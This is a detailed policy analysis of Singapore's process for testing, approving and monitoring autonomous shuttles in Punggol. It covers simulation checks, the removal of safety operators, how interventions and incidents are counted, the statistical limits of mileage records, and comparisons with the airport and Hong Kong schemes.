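Track tests can't directly confirm a low failure probability. Showing with 95% confidence that an AV fails less than once in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. But an assessor can learn a lot from a few dozen runs by comparing how the simulated and real vehicles move, instead of whether they crash. If the simulated shuttle stops 4 m short of the dummy and the real one stops 2 m short, the simulator overestimates the shuttle's stopping margin, even though both shuttles passed.

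These comparisons should include wet roads and poor light, since a simulator that is accurate on a dry afternoon may be wrong at night. The assessor should choose the cases after the developer has submitted its simulated results. Otherwise the developer could adjust the simulator to match those cases and leave it inaccurate in others.

### Training to the test

Random sampling makes it harder to train to the test than a fixed circuit does. A developer that knows the distribution but not the particular scenarios has to prepare for the full range of scenarios, which is good engineering if the distribution matches real traffic.

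Problems arise where the tests differ from real streets. A developer might tune its AV to the way simulated pedestrians walk, or neglect scenarios just outside the range the regulator calls foreseeable. Under de Gelder and Op den Camp's procedure, the developer also proposes the list of tests, so it has a reason to leave out those it expects its AV to fail.

The assessor can counter this by keeping some recordings secret and drawing the final tests from them. If the AV does much worse on the secret scenarios than on the published ones, it has probably been tuned to the published ones. The assessor must replace the secret set from time to time, because explaining a failure to a developer reveals part of the set. Singapore's plan to feed new driving data into the database would help if the newest recordings don't go to developers first. Developers will already have the recordings that their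 own vehicles made, so each developer's tests should use recordings from other sources.

### Approval after a software update

The Singapore framework handles change after approval mainly through monitoring, and requires the developer to upload driving data almost in real time. Op den Camp and de Gelder want such monitoring to detect when an AV stops behaving like the system that passed, including after an over-the-air update. A European project called CERTAIN is due to develop methods for this by 2028.

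Before approving driverless service, the LTA also looks at how a company manages changes, according to *LTA reveals how AVs are tested before hitting Singaporean roads*, an article by AfMA, an Australasian fleet managers' association. This review covers the company's procedures, and a company with good procedures can still release a bad update.

It is better to test an update before it goes on the road than to rely on monitoring to catch problems afterwards. If an update doubled the failure rate in the invented example, the AV would still injure someone only once in about 227,000 km, and a small fleet might drive for months before anyone noticed.

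Simulation is well suited to comparing an old version of the software with a new one because it can put both through exactly the same scenarios. Errors in the estimated distribution of scenarios affect both versions, so they should distort the comparison less than an absolute failure rate. Suppose the old version crashes in 40 of 100,000 simulations and the new one in 31. The update looks like an improvement, but six of the 31 crashes might be in scenarios that the old version handled safely. The assessor should look at those six first, because they may reveal a new fault.

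The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. Correcting the position of a bus stop on the map may require only a few checks at that stop. Retraining the model that recognises pedestrians could change the AV's behaviour on every street, so it requires a full set of simulations and some physical tests. The LTA could make this retesting a condition of the authorisation.

Delaying an urgent security fix may be more dangerous than installing it untested. The LTA could let the company install the fix at once but require lower speeds or a safety operator on board until the tests are complete.

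## Removing the safety operator in stages

A safety operator can keep a software mistake from becoming a crash, so the LTA asks for more evidence before removing the operator than before letting the vehicle onto the road. The government has a practical reason to remove operators, since AVs can't relieve Singapore's shortage of drivers while operators are still on board. A five-seat shuttle with an operator uses more labour per passenger than an ordinary bus.

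### Two assessment tracks

The Land Transport Authority puts each AV meant for public roads on one of two tracks. The "deployable" track leads to driverless service. To enter it, an applicant needs a viable use for the vehicles and a realistic plan for deploying them. The AV model must also have a strong record in similar uses, built with several vehicles over at least a year.

A deployable AV first takes Milestone 1, the closed-circuit test. The company then demonstrates the vehicle at the site where it will run. A document review then covers how the company will manage the vehicles for this use in Singapore. A remote operations assessment examines the control room's equipment and procedures, because its staff will be the only people left to help a vehicle that gets stuck.

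The last step is the Deployment Readiness Assessment (DRA). For a set period, the LTA uses data from the AV's actual route to assess the vehicle and its remote-control system together, while a safety operator stays on board to intervene. The acting minister's reply of May 2026, published by the Ministry of Transport, indicates that an AV must meet the DRA's metrics before it carries passengers and again before it runs without a safety operator.

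The second track is for "developmental" AVs, which lack such a record. They take Milestone 1, and those meant for complex sites also take Milestone 2, which adds simulation and road driving. The safety operator stays on board throughout. To go driverless, the company must pass Milestone 2, keep a good record for a fixed period, present a viable use and then join the deployable track. The LTA does not appear to publish how long that period is or what counts as a good record.

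A Singapore start-up with a new vehicle must therefore do more before it can remove the safety operator than a Guangzhou company that already runs a fleet at home. This is reasonable on safety grounds, but it favours large foreign suppliers and so makes Singapore more dependent on imported software.

### Credit for driving abroad

A small state gives credit for foreign driving experience mainly because it can't produce enough of its own. Grab's shuttles covered 123,000 km in the first nine months of 2026 (Wong, *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, 2026). To show with 95% confidence that they injure someone less than once per million km, the LTA would need about 3 million km without an injury, which would take 18 years at that pace. Grab plans to expand from 10 vehicles to 50 (CNA, *Grab to expand autonomous vehicle fleet from 10 to 50*, 2026), but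 even then it would take several years.

Parts of a foreign driving record should transfer well to Singapore. A sensor that rarely fails in Guangzhou will probably rarely fail in Punggol, and pedestrians look much the same in both places. Guangzhou also has heavy rain, so a record from there is a better guide to driving in Singapore's weather than one from a desert city.

Driving software is harder to transfer between countries that drive on opposite sides of the road. In China, a left turn crosses oncoming traffic, while in Singapore a right turn does. The software needs new maps and new rules about who gives way, and any part trained on Chinese traffic may predict that vehicles will come from the wrong side. Signs, road markings and the habits of local motorcyclists differ too.

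The foreign record may also come from driving in easier conditions. In *Tough questions lie ahead as Singapore accelerates push for driverless vehicles* (Kok, 2025), a Straits Times journalist who had ridden in both suppliers' vehicles noted that until recently the vehicles had kept to areas far from Guangzhou's centre. Pony.ai had run a commercial service in the outlying district of Nansha since 2022, but its new routes from downtown still needed a safety driver because they used expressways. WeRide's bus in the city centre ran only from 7pm to 9pm.

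As published, the LTA's condition of a year with several vehicles does not account for these differences. Three buses running for two hours every evening at 15 km/h would cover about 33,000 km in a year, while a fleet of hundreds might cover millions. The condition also leaves open whether the foreign vehicles must have run without an operator, although a year of supervised driving is much weaker evidence for removing the operator than a year without one.

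Comparing the first months of local driving with the foreign record is a good way to decide how much credit that record should get. If an AV needed help every 5,000 km in Guangzhou but every 500 km in Punggol, the LTA should give the Guangzhou record little weight until the local figure improves.

### An airport scheme with published numbers

Singapore's aviation authority (CAAS) has a similar scheme for driverless vehicles on the airside, the part of an airport where aircraft park and move. Its *Guidance on the Use of Autonomous Vehicles at the Airside* (2025) is advice to airport operators, who run the tests, and gives many of the figures that the LTA leaves out.

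A new vehicle goes through a closed-area phase and then four phases of live driving. The last two phases also test the remote operators. If the vehicle works day and night, it must cover more than 41,000 km, or the equivalent in hours. A vehicle with a record at other airports can replace this distance with at least 12 continuous weeks of live driving, a test of the control centre, and another 8 weeks of live driving with the control centre in use. A safety driver stays on board throughout.

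A vehicle qualifies for the shorter route only if the same model has worked at other airports for a year, with a combined fleet distance of at least 46,000 km and no at-fault incidents. For a model from public roads, the minimum distance is 100,000 km, and the vehicle also needs an assessment of whether it suits an airport.

The ban on incidents disqualifies a fleet that has caused one minor scrape in 10 million km, but lets a fleet qualify after 100,000 km without an incident. The first fleet's record is far better, since 100,000 clean kilometres show with 95% confidence only that a fleet causes less than one incident per 33,000 km. A maximum incident rate would make more sense than a ban.

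CAAS also defines what counts as the same vehicle. The sensors, processors, driving software and configuration must match, apart from routine updates and changes for local traffic rules, signs, road surfaces and weather. Every foreign vehicle needs such local changes to operate in Singapore, but the foreign record provides the least evidence about them, so the local tests need to concentrate on them.

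The guidance's limits on the incident rate for new vehicles are less demanding than they look. In the longest phase, of 27,500 km, the rate must be below 0.109 per 1,000 km at 95% confidence. If a vehicle covers that distance without an incident, the upper bound on its rate is almost exactly the same, because 3 divided by 27.5 is 0.109. The limit therefore adds nothing to the rule against causing incidents, and it still allows a true rate of about one incident every 9,200 km.

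The rain requirement is more useful. A vehicle must drive safely for 120 minutes in rain of at least 3 mm per five minutes, and for 30 minutes in rain of at least 5 mm per five minutes. If it doesn't rain hard enough during the tests, the vehicle may go driverless in dry weather but must carry a safety driver in wet weather. The LTA could likewise remove the operator in Punggol in one set of conditions at a time.

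The airport scheme also suggests what a good remote operations assessment would include. The testers disable parts of the control centre, switch off the vehicle's sensors or cameras, leave it stuck behind an obstacle and send it an unsafe command. The vehicle should carry out a command only after checking that the command is safe, so a tired operator can't order it into the path of a truck.

Kok reported that the number of vehicles one person may supervise is unsettled even in Guangzhou. CAAS sets no limit for vehicles with a track record elsewhere, as long as the operator can show that all of them are managed safely and effectively. The test should include simultaneous calls for help. If each vehicle needs three minutes of help every two hours, an operator with ten vehicles would already be helping another vehicle when about one call in five came in. With four vehicles, it would be about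 one in fourteen.

### The Punggol shuttles

LTA's *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* (2025), for example, set out three phases for the shuttles: preparation without passengers, free trial rides and paid service. During preparation, the companies map the routes and calibrate the sensors, and the safety operators learn how the vehicles behave. The shuttles are presumably on the deployable track, because the LTA said when it announced the routes that both technology suppliers had a proven record overseas.

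| | Grab with WeRide | ComfortDelGro with Pony.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-circuit test | September 2025 | Passed by 11 December 2025 |
| Driving in Punggol without passengers | From mid-October 2025, with approval for the whole fleet by 13 November | Under way by January 2026 |
| Free rides for invited passengers | 12 January 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Free rides for the public | 1 April 2026 | 22 June 2026 |

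Most of the dates for ComfortDelGro come from *Punggol Autonomous Shuttle Services*, a page on the transport enthusiasts' site Land Transport Guru. Wong (2026) confirms the June opening in *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol*. The company first opened a 25-minute route to the public and planned to add a 50-minute one in July, according to Southeast Asia Infrastructure's *ComfortDelGro launches public autonomous shuttle service in Singapore*.

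Mothership (2026) reported that Grab's shuttles had driven more than 10,000 km on Route 1 without incident before the first invited passengers boarded. This is the closest thing to a public figure for the DRA's first stage, but it is the distance the shuttles drove, and the LTA may have required much more or much less.

Paid service has taken longer than planned. In March 2026, the Land Transport Authority expected Grab to start charging a flat $4 fare from mid-year. In July it announced that fares would instead start with an on-demand service. Almost 60% of the riders it surveyed wanted to choose where they got on and off, and about 40% wanted more direct routes. Grab (2026) planned to let trial riders book direct journeys between existing stops within a few months, and to open the service to the public and charge fares in the fourth quarter.

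On-demand service can shorten journeys, but it makes the safety case harder. A shuttle that leaves its usual loop may take streets and turns it has not driven before, so its record on the loop is weaker evidence that it will drive safely. In November, after a near miss on one of the new routes, the LTA had Grab pause some of its testing. Rides were still free at that point, according to AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026), and there is no sign that paid service had begun by 4 December.

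The Punggol shuttles still carry safety operators, and the plans for removing them have become more cautious. Tech Edition's *Self-driving shuttles to begin rolling through Punggol by late 2025* reported that in 2025 Sun Xueling, a senior minister of state, thought the operators would probably leave in the third phase. By that September, the LTA's plan kept them on board at all times, even in paid service. The Star's *Autonomous buses will soon be taking to the streets of Singapore* (2025) reported that the authorities had planned to switch a separate bus pilot to remote supervision after six months of testing. In Punggol, the switch now depends on first showing that the shuttles can handle their routes. That is a better condition than a date, provided that somebody defines what counts as proof. By July, Grab was preparing for the change by training six of its more than 20 certified safety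 operators to work remotely.

### What an intervention shows

The minister was asked for quantifiable metrics but gave no figures for the DRA's two technical measures, distance driven without intervention and handling of varied traffic.

The distance measure relies on safety operators, who must watch the road for hours, mostly without touching the controls, and decide within a second or two whether an unexpected movement is a mistake. On 17 January 2026, a ComfortDelGro vehicle on a road test in Punggol changed lanes after detecting an object that was not on the road. The safety operator saw no reason for the manoeuvre and took over, but could not complete it in time, and the vehicle hit a road divider. According to LTA (2026), a simulation showed that the vehicle would probably have finished the lane change safely by itself.

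It isn't clear whether this collision should count against the software. The officer's intervention caused it, but the officer took over because the software had moved the vehicle out of its lane for something that was not in its way. It is hard to supervise a vehicle when its correct manoeuvres look like errors. The LTA and ComfortDelGro revised their procedures for taking control, and in *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol*, Siow told Parliament that the incident showed why officers need time to get used to the vehicles.

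Other interventions have little to do with danger. SUTD's *Inside Punggol's Autonomous Shuttle Trial* describes how the researchers' shuttle met another in a narrow passage near Punggol Plaza, and the other shuttle's operator had to steer it out of the way. By its account, nobody was at risk. A count of safety failures should exclude this intervention, but the LTA should include it when assessing remote operations, because a driverless shuttle would have needed help from the control room.

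A low intervention count can also be misleading, because operators intervene less when they are inattentive or trust the vehicle too much. They also work for companies that want approval. Grab has a stake in WeRide, according to Fortune (2025), so it has a financial interest in the software its staff supervise. There is no evidence that Grab discourages its operators from taking over, but the LTA should check video of close calls in which nobody touched the controls.

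When and where the vehicles cover their distance also matters. Land Transport Guru lists Grab's fixed routes as running from 9.30am to 5.30pm, Monday to Saturday, so even a high mileage on them is little evidence of how the shuttles drive after dark or in the morning rush. At the airport, CAAS requires new tests if an operator extends a daytime service into the evening.

The counting rule may matter even more than the distance. Suppose the LTA required 5,000 km without an intervention and let the company start again after each one. An AV that needed an intervention every 2,000 km on average would have only an 8% chance of passing on any one attempt. But if it kept driving, it would pass after about 22,000 km on average, which would take Grab's fleet around seven weeks at its 2026 pace. A limit on the intervention rate over the whole period would prevent this.

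CAAS has a better rule for which interventions to count, because it includes only those needed "to prevent an incident". Applying the rule requires a judgement about what would have happened without the takeover, and a simulation like the one after the January collision can help. But if the company runs the simulation, it has a reason to find that its vehicle would have avoided an incident. The LTA should therefore record every intervention, have CETRAN review the doubtful ones, and look at both the total number and the number needed to prevent an incident.

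The DRA also includes measures of public acceptance. In the LTA's surveys of July 2026, 99% of about 900 respondents said they felt safe. This is encouraging for the service but weak evidence of safety, since passengers can feel comfortable in a vehicle that would miss a rare hazard. The respondents had also chosen to ride and had an operator beside them. A survey of Punggol's pedestrians and cyclists, who did not choose to take part, would be more informative.

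### Whether to publish the thresholds

The LTA has good reasons not to publish its figures. A company that knows the required distance could drive it on quiet streets and discourage its operators from taking control. A figure that suits a small shuttle in Punggol would be wrong for a bus on an expressway, and the LTA may want to raise it as it learns more. A company that met a published figure might also press for approval while the assessors still had doubts.

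But applicants presumably learn roughly what the LTA expects, so secrecy mainly keeps the thresholds from the public, as it does with the confidential test documents. Publishing the thresholds beforehand would also make it harder for a government eager to launch a service to lower them quietly. Kok argued for more openness about the risks, and the LTA has since started a quarterly report on AVs to give the public an "evidence-based" understanding of how they perform. Without the thresholds, a reader of that report can't tell whether 123,000 km is nearly enough to remove the operators or only a small part of what the LTA wants.

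On balance, publication seems better. The LTA could publish the minimum distance for each type of service, the rule for counting interventions, and the hours and weather that the driving must cover. It could describe these as necessary but not sufficient, which would leave it free to refuse a vehicle that met them. The specific scenarios that assessors look for should stay secret, because a developer could tune its software to them. When a vehicle starts running without an operator on board, the LTA should also publish the results for that route, so that people who live along it can see what the decision was based on.

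## Monitoring vehicles on the road and acting on incidents

The LTA published its first *Autonomous Vehicle Pulse Report* on 4 December 2026. The quarterly report, which Transport Minister Jeffrey Siow had announced at the start of November, covers how far AVs drive, what passengers think of them and what goes wrong. Before it was published, the public had mostly heard about incidents one at a time, through company statements, press releases and videos filmed by passers-by.

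### The fleet in figures

Singapore's 30 approved AVs drove about 189,300 km between January and September and provided 35,600 passenger rides. Wong (2026) reports in *Singapore AVs log 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* that Grab's vehicles covered 123,000 km of this, ComfortDelGro's 54,500 km and WeRide's 3,500 km. The six logistics and utility vehicles drove 5,700 km in total.

Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language daily, reports in *陆交局发首份自驾车季度报告 今年来七起事故未造成人员伤亡* (2026) that more than half of the distance, 98,700 km, and 65% of the rides came in the third quarter. Because the programme is growing quickly, much of the record is only a few months old.

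AVs have also created 150 full-time jobs, including safety operators and remote operators, which is five jobs per vehicle. The programme is meant to relieve a shortage of drivers, but for now the AVs need more staff than the buses they might replace. The number of jobs per vehicle should fall as the fleet grows and operators no longer ride in the vehicles.

### Seven incidents or zero accidents

The LTA listed three incidents in the third quarter and four more between October and 3 December. All seven involved passenger vehicles, and nobody was hurt. The later four presumably include a near miss with a schoolgirl on 5 November. The LTA was still investigating all four in early December, and testing remained paused at some junctions.

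The table shows the incidents whose circumstances are public. It also includes a January collision, which is not one of the seven because their list starts in July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Contact | The LTA's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | A ComfortDelGro vehicle hit a road divider as its operator took over | Yes | The takeover led to the collision |
| August to September, two incidents | A driver hit an AV from behind after it slowed to give way or check traffic | Yes | AVs apparently not at fault |
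| August to September | An AV braked as it approached a green light, and two vehicles behind had to brake | No | Reviewing the vehicle's performance with the operator |
| 5 November | A Grab vehicle turning left nearly hit a girl on a crossing | No | Under investigation |

Newspapers gave conflicting accounts of this record. Wong reported "zero accidents" in nine months, while CNA put seven incidents in its headline. Lianhe Zaobao called all seven *shigu*, or accidents, although at least two involved no contact. Berita Harian, a Malay-language daily, specified that no crash had caused injury or death, but its subheading placed all seven incidents in the first nine months, even though four came later.

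The number of accidents depends on the definition. There were none if an accident means a crash that injures someone, but if it means any collision, there were at least three by the end of September, one with the road divider and two in which vehicles were hit from behind. Most people would call being hit from behind an accident, so "accident-free" is misleading unless "injury" precedes it. "Seven incidents" is accurate, but it counts an AV that another driver ran into the same as one that nearly hit a child.

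The LTA found the AVs not at fault in two of the seven incidents, presumably the two rear-end collisions. The authorities considered two others to be breaches of traffic rules, according to CNA, which leaves three in neither group.

Fault matters for insurance, but it is a poor measure of safety, because an AV that brakes when people don't expect it could be hit from behind repeatedly without being at fault. TRL's *Road Incident Taxonomy*, a British report on how to record safety events involving low-speed AVs, warns of new types of collision and of road users who struggle with vehicles that behave in unfamiliar ways. The rear-end collisions may be a mild example. A driver following at 40 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 17 m before braking. Many drivers in towns follow more closely than that and avoid a collision because they can usually guess when the car in front will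 slow down, but few would expect it to brake at a green light.

The braking at the green light is therefore worth as much attention as the two collisions, because it may be the same behaviour with luckier timing.

The LTA could get a better count by requiring a report whenever an AV touches anything, brakes harder than a set limit, passes within a set distance of a pedestrian or breaks a traffic rule. The data recorder on every AV already stores most of the necessary data. The count would then no longer depend on whether somebody complained or was filming, and readers could compare one quarter with the next, which is difficult now. There have been four incidents in the roughly nine weeks since October began, compared with three in the previous thirteen weeks, but outsiders can't tell whether the rate has risen without knowing the distance driven since September. The numbers are also so small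 that chance could easily explain the difference.

### The road divider in January

ComfortDelGro's vehicle was on a mapping and familiarisation drive along Edgedale Plains, a street in Punggol, at about 3.10pm on 17 January, with no passengers on board. A spokesperson first told Mothership (2026) that the vehicle had detected a small object on the road and that the collision happened while the safety operator was taking over the steering.

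The LTA's review, published twelve days later, also blamed the takeover but gave a different account of the object, saying it "was not on the road". The sensors may have picked up something real on the verge, in which case the vehicle was too cautious. Or nothing may have been there, and a false detection would be more worrying because it could happen anywhere. The LTA called the lane change a correct precaution, which fits the first explanation better, but it did not say what the object was.

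Closed-circuit tests would not easily have revealed this problem, because they examine only the vehicle, and the vehicle and its operator together caused the collision. Either might have avoided the divider alone, but the operator could not tell from the view through the windscreen what the software was about to do. A display showing what the vehicle has detected and its planned path might help, if the operator has time to look at it. The LTA could also recreate the situation on the track by making a vehicle swerve for no visible reason and watching how its operator responds.

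A record limited to collisions in autonomous mode would leave this one out, because the takeover had ended autonomous mode and a person was driving when the vehicle hit the divider. It would also omit any other crash in which the operator took over just before impact. American federal reporting rules avoid this by including crashes in which the driving system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds.

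ComfortDelGro kept its vehicles off the road for a "safety timeout", which the LTA lifted on 30 January once the review was complete. A thirteen-day pause seems reasonable for a low-stakes collision. The full stop also caused little disruption, because the service had not yet opened to passengers.

### The left turn in November

On 5 November, a Grab vehicle testing a new route for the planned on-demand service turned left at a junction on Punggol Field Walk, close to the site of the January collision. The lights were green for both the vehicle and the pedestrians on the crossing it was turning across. A girl stepped off the kerb and, according to *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026), a video posted that night shows her stopping as the vehicle passes in front of her and a woman pulling her away.

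The LTA's preliminary data showed that the vehicle had detected both pedestrians and was tracking them continuously. They had been standing still for some time. When the girl began to cross, the vehicle started braking and steered right. The safety operator then took over, kept braking and steered further away.

So the cameras and lidar worked. The vehicle seems to have acted as if two people standing at a crossing would stay there. A human driver turning across a crossing with a green pedestrian signal is supposed to give way to pedestrians, and a careful driver would expect a child at the kerb to step out.

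A vehicle that brakes only after a child steps off the kerb may not stop in time. Suppose it is turning at 20 km/h, takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 3 m/s². It travels about 8 m before stopping, so if it is closer than that when she steps out, it can't stop short of her path. Walking at 1.5 m/s, she can cover the 2 m from the kerb to the vehicle's path in 1.3 seconds, and in that time the vehicle would travel about 7 m without braking. At 10 km/h it would need less than 3 m to stop. The safe behaviour is to slow down while she is still on the pavement, which requires the software to act on what she might do.

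The figures are illustrative, but they show how the near miss could follow an earlier pass on the track. In the closed-circuit test that one of Grab's shuttles took in 2025, the person and both dummies were already in the road or entering it. A pedestrian who waits at a green signal and then crosses is harder to test, because the examiner has to assess how the vehicle behaves before the pedestrian moves. CETRAN could stage this cheaply by having a dummy wait for a different length of time on each run.

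The vehicle had begun to avoid the girl when the operator took over, so it is unclear whether it would have missed her on its own. The LTA published the result of a simulation after the January collision, and it should do the same here, even if the result is embarrassing. This case is more important than the January one because it bears directly on whether shuttles can run in Punggol with nobody on board.

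The LTA directed Grab to stop testing "at such junctions" until it finishes investigating, and said it would review whether vehicles should respond differently. This order is narrower than the January timeout. Unlike a blanket suspension, it targets the weakness and lets the rest of the testing continue. But the public can't tell which junctions count, or whether the pause covers the same turn on routes that already carry passengers. As reported, the order applies only to Grab. ComfortDelGro's vehicles run different software and may handle the turn well, but the LTA has good reason to require the company to demonstrate that.

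It also reminded pedestrians to wait for traffic to stop completely before crossing. This advice, though sensible from a parent, is less satisfactory as a regulator's response, because the girl had a green signal and the vehicles have to cope with children who do not know the advice.

Within about a day, more than 260,000 people had viewed the video, over twenty times as many as had ridden in the shuttles by mid-July. CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) reported that parents of young children were especially worried, but that residents were still open to the trials continuing. The LTA's survey for the third quarter found that 98% of 2,330 passengers felt safe, but it was finished before the near miss. TRL cautions that even a proven safety benefit may not win public trust if the incidents that occur are particularly unpalatable. A near miss with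 a child on a crossing is that kind of incident, even though nobody was hurt. The next Pulse Report, due by February 2027, may show whether passengers' confidence has fallen.

### What 189,300 km without an injury can show

Suppose that AVs cause or suffer injury crashes at random, at a steady rate of *r* per kilometre. The probability of getting through *n* kilometres without one is

*P* = e^(−*rn*)

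Setting this probability to 5% gives *rn* = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the 95% upper limit on *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 189,300 km, the limit is one injury crash per 63,000 km.

Human drivers in Singapore do far better than that. Police record roughly 7,000 injury accidents a year, and the country has about a million motor vehicles. If each vehicle averages 17,000 km a year, there is one injury accident for every 2.4 million km driven. Many accidents involve two vehicles, so the average vehicle is in one perhaps every 1.2 million km. This is the fairer comparison because the AV figures count any crash that an AV is in. The limit for the AVs is still some 19 times worse. The record is consistent with AVs being much safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

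To show that AVs match the human figure, the fleet would need to drive about 3.6 million km without an injury, which would take nine years at its third-quarter pace. A single injury would raise the required distance, since the upper limit on the injury rate after one event is about 4.7/*n*. The limit is higher still for each part of the fleet, because each has driven less than the whole. The LTA reports no incidents for the logistics and utility vehicles, but they drove only 5,700 km. At the passenger fleet's third-quarter incident rate, they would have had about an 84% chance of no incidents over that distance.

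The steady rate is also an assumption. The distance combines different vehicles, suppliers and routes, and successive versions of the software.

The most serious limitation is that Grab's and ComfortDelGro's vehicles, which drove about 94% of the distance, had safety operators on board. The record therefore measures how safely a vehicle and a trained person drive together. If operators prevented nine out of ten injuries the software would have caused, the same clean record would be compatible with a driverless injury rate of one per 6,300 km. Operators can also make things worse, as in January, so the driverless rate isn't necessarily higher. Interventions would be better evidence of driverless safety than distance is. The LTA already uses distance without intervention in its Deployment Readiness Assessment, but press accounts of the Pulse Report give no figure for it.

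### The argument from distance and the large fleets

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same formula, an AV fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before AVs went on sale, and that regulators would need other methods as well as rules that could adapt as evidence came in.

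The calculation is much less favourable for a small state. About 140 people a year die on Singapore's roads, or one per 120 million km, using the same rough estimate of traffic. The present autonomous fleet would need to drive for around 900 years to show that its death rate is no higher.

Since 2016, some fleets in the United States have become large enough to overcome part of the problem. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles (about 91 million km) with human benchmarks for the same cities. The robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious or worse injury, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Unlike Singapore's figures, these measure how the vehicles perform with nobody at the wheel. The researchers worked for Waymo, but American companies must report such crashes to the federal government, which gives outsiders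 data they can check.

Insurance claims show a similar result. Swiss Re, a reinsurer working with Waymo, found that Waymo vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. These were liability claims, which would mostly exclude crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo vehicle, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the vehicles brake in ways that surprise people.

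This is strong evidence that one company's system injures fewer people than human drivers do in the cities where it drives. It is consistent with Kalra and Paddock. The 2025 study covers about a fifth of the distance they required for evidence about deaths, and Waymo drove that distance in a driverless service that regulators had already allowed, which meant accepting the risk before the evidence existed.

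A small state can wait and let larger countries take that risk, but Waymo's record is weak evidence about the software from Guangzhou that drives the shuttles in Punggol. To assess that software, the LTA would need the suppliers' crash records from China, with distances driven and crash definitions that it can check, and a human benchmark for the streets where the shuttles run. It could start on the benchmark now by using police records and traffic counts for Punggol to work out how often human drivers hit pedestrians while turning left there, which is the comparison that parents in the district are likely to care about.

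## How other small jurisdictions approve driverless vehicles

Three small jurisdictions have so far reached different decisions about the same developer, WeRide. In Punggol, Singapore, its software drives Grab's shuttles with an operator on board. In Abu Dhabi, its robotaxis have carried the public with no operator inside since November 2025. In the Furttal, a valley near Zurich, its cars still have a safety driver at the wheel. The comparison is rough because the vehicles, streets and software versions differ.

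Every regulator has to judge the vehicle, the streets it will use and the company that will run it. For each, it can do the assessment itself, require a hired tester, accept the company's own evidence or accept a foreign authority's approval. Most regimes mix these methods, and some that look like clear examples of one method depend on another.

### Hired testers and published distances

Hong Kong authorised AV trials one at a time from 2017, using movement permits. It replaced the permits with a dedicated regime on 1 March 2024, according to the Hong Kong Transport Department's *Trials of Autonomous Vehicles*. Under the Road Traffic (Autonomous Vehicles) Regulation, a company needs a pilot licence for its scheme and a certificate for each vehicle, and the vehicles must pass an examination.

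The Hong Kong Transport Department's *Code of Practice for Trial and Pilot Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) contains what Singapore's LTA keeps to itself, the distance an AV must drive before the operator may leave. Ignoring the Code is not an offence, but a court may take it into account. These are the steps for an AV that will run without anyone on board to take over:

| Stage | Backup operator | Load | Minimum |
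|---|---|---|---|
| Closed road | Not specified | Not specified | Scenario tests, then 1,000 km or 48 hours |
| Open road 1 | In the vehicle | Empty | 2,500 km or 120 hours |
| Open road 2 | In the vehicle | Passengers or goods | 27,500 km or 1,320 hours |
| Open road 3 | Remote | Empty | 5,000 km or 240 hours |
| Open road 4 | Remote | Passengers or goods | 5,000 km or 240 hours |

The total of 41,000 km is close to what Singapore's aviation authority requires for a new airport vehicle, and the longest stage is the same length in both. An AV that keeps its operator on board needs to drive only 2,500 km in the second open-road stage and skips the last two stages.

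Each stage must be free of "irregularities", such as traffic offences, at-fault accidents or losses of control. As with the airport scheme, passing is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Driving 40,000 km on open roads without an irregularity shows with 95% confidence only that irregularities happen less than once every 13,000 km or so.

The open-road distances are totals for all vehicles of the same model and configuration, although each vehicle must cover at least 500 km per stage. Five cars driving 150 km a day would finish the open-road stages in under two months. Baidu, the Chinese technology company that holds the first licence, ran its first test with nobody on board more than 19 months after that licence began, so the distance requirement can't explain most of the delay. Vehicle examinations, mapping and step-by-step approvals probably took much of the time.

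The choice between kilometres and hours also matters because it lets slower vehicles finish a stage after covering less distance. Each pair of figures implies an average speed of about 21 km/h, so a bus that averages 10 km/h could complete the longest stage after 13,200 km. That is reasonable for a slow bus, but a faster car could also use the hours option by spending much of its time in traffic jams.

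In Hong Kong, the company runs the track tests to a Chinese national standard or an equivalent, and a third-party testing organisation must endorse the report. Hong Kong therefore doesn't have to pay for a test centre like Singapore's CETRAN. But the company presumably chooses and pays the tester, which gives the tester a reason to please it. The Code requires a "local authority" to recognise the tester but doesn't define "local", so a mainland Chinese laboratory might qualify.

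Only 20% of the vehicles in an identical batch have to take the track test. Testing only a sample makes sense for software, which is the same in every car, but less sense for hardware. If three cars in a batch of 30 had a misaligned sensor, testing six would miss all three about half the time. The 500 km that each car must drive on open roads gives the company another chance to notice a fault.

Hong Kong is therefore only partly an example of independent assessment. The hired tester confirms the results, but the Transport Department decides how much weight to give them. The department may also adjust the distances case by case if a company submits simulations or road tests from elsewhere.

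In late November 2026, the department listed nine pilot licences covering 69 vehicles. Baidu held three of the licences, covering 50 of the vehicles. The other holders were the Airport Authority, the railway company MTR and three bus or coach operators, mostly with one to four vehicles each.

Hong Kong moved to remote operation in steps. In February 2026, the department let remote operators monitor cars on Airport Island while operators stayed on board (Global Times, *World's first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system*, 2026). On 27 July, tests began there with no operator inside the cars. The cars carried purple labels to warn other road users, and the first day went smoothly even in the rain, according to the Hong Kong government's news service (2026). The route includes roundabouts and junctions where the car must give way. Elsewhere, people remain on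 board, including a backup operator in each of MTR's four cars, which will link two railway stations (*Autonomous vehicles trial approved*, 2026).

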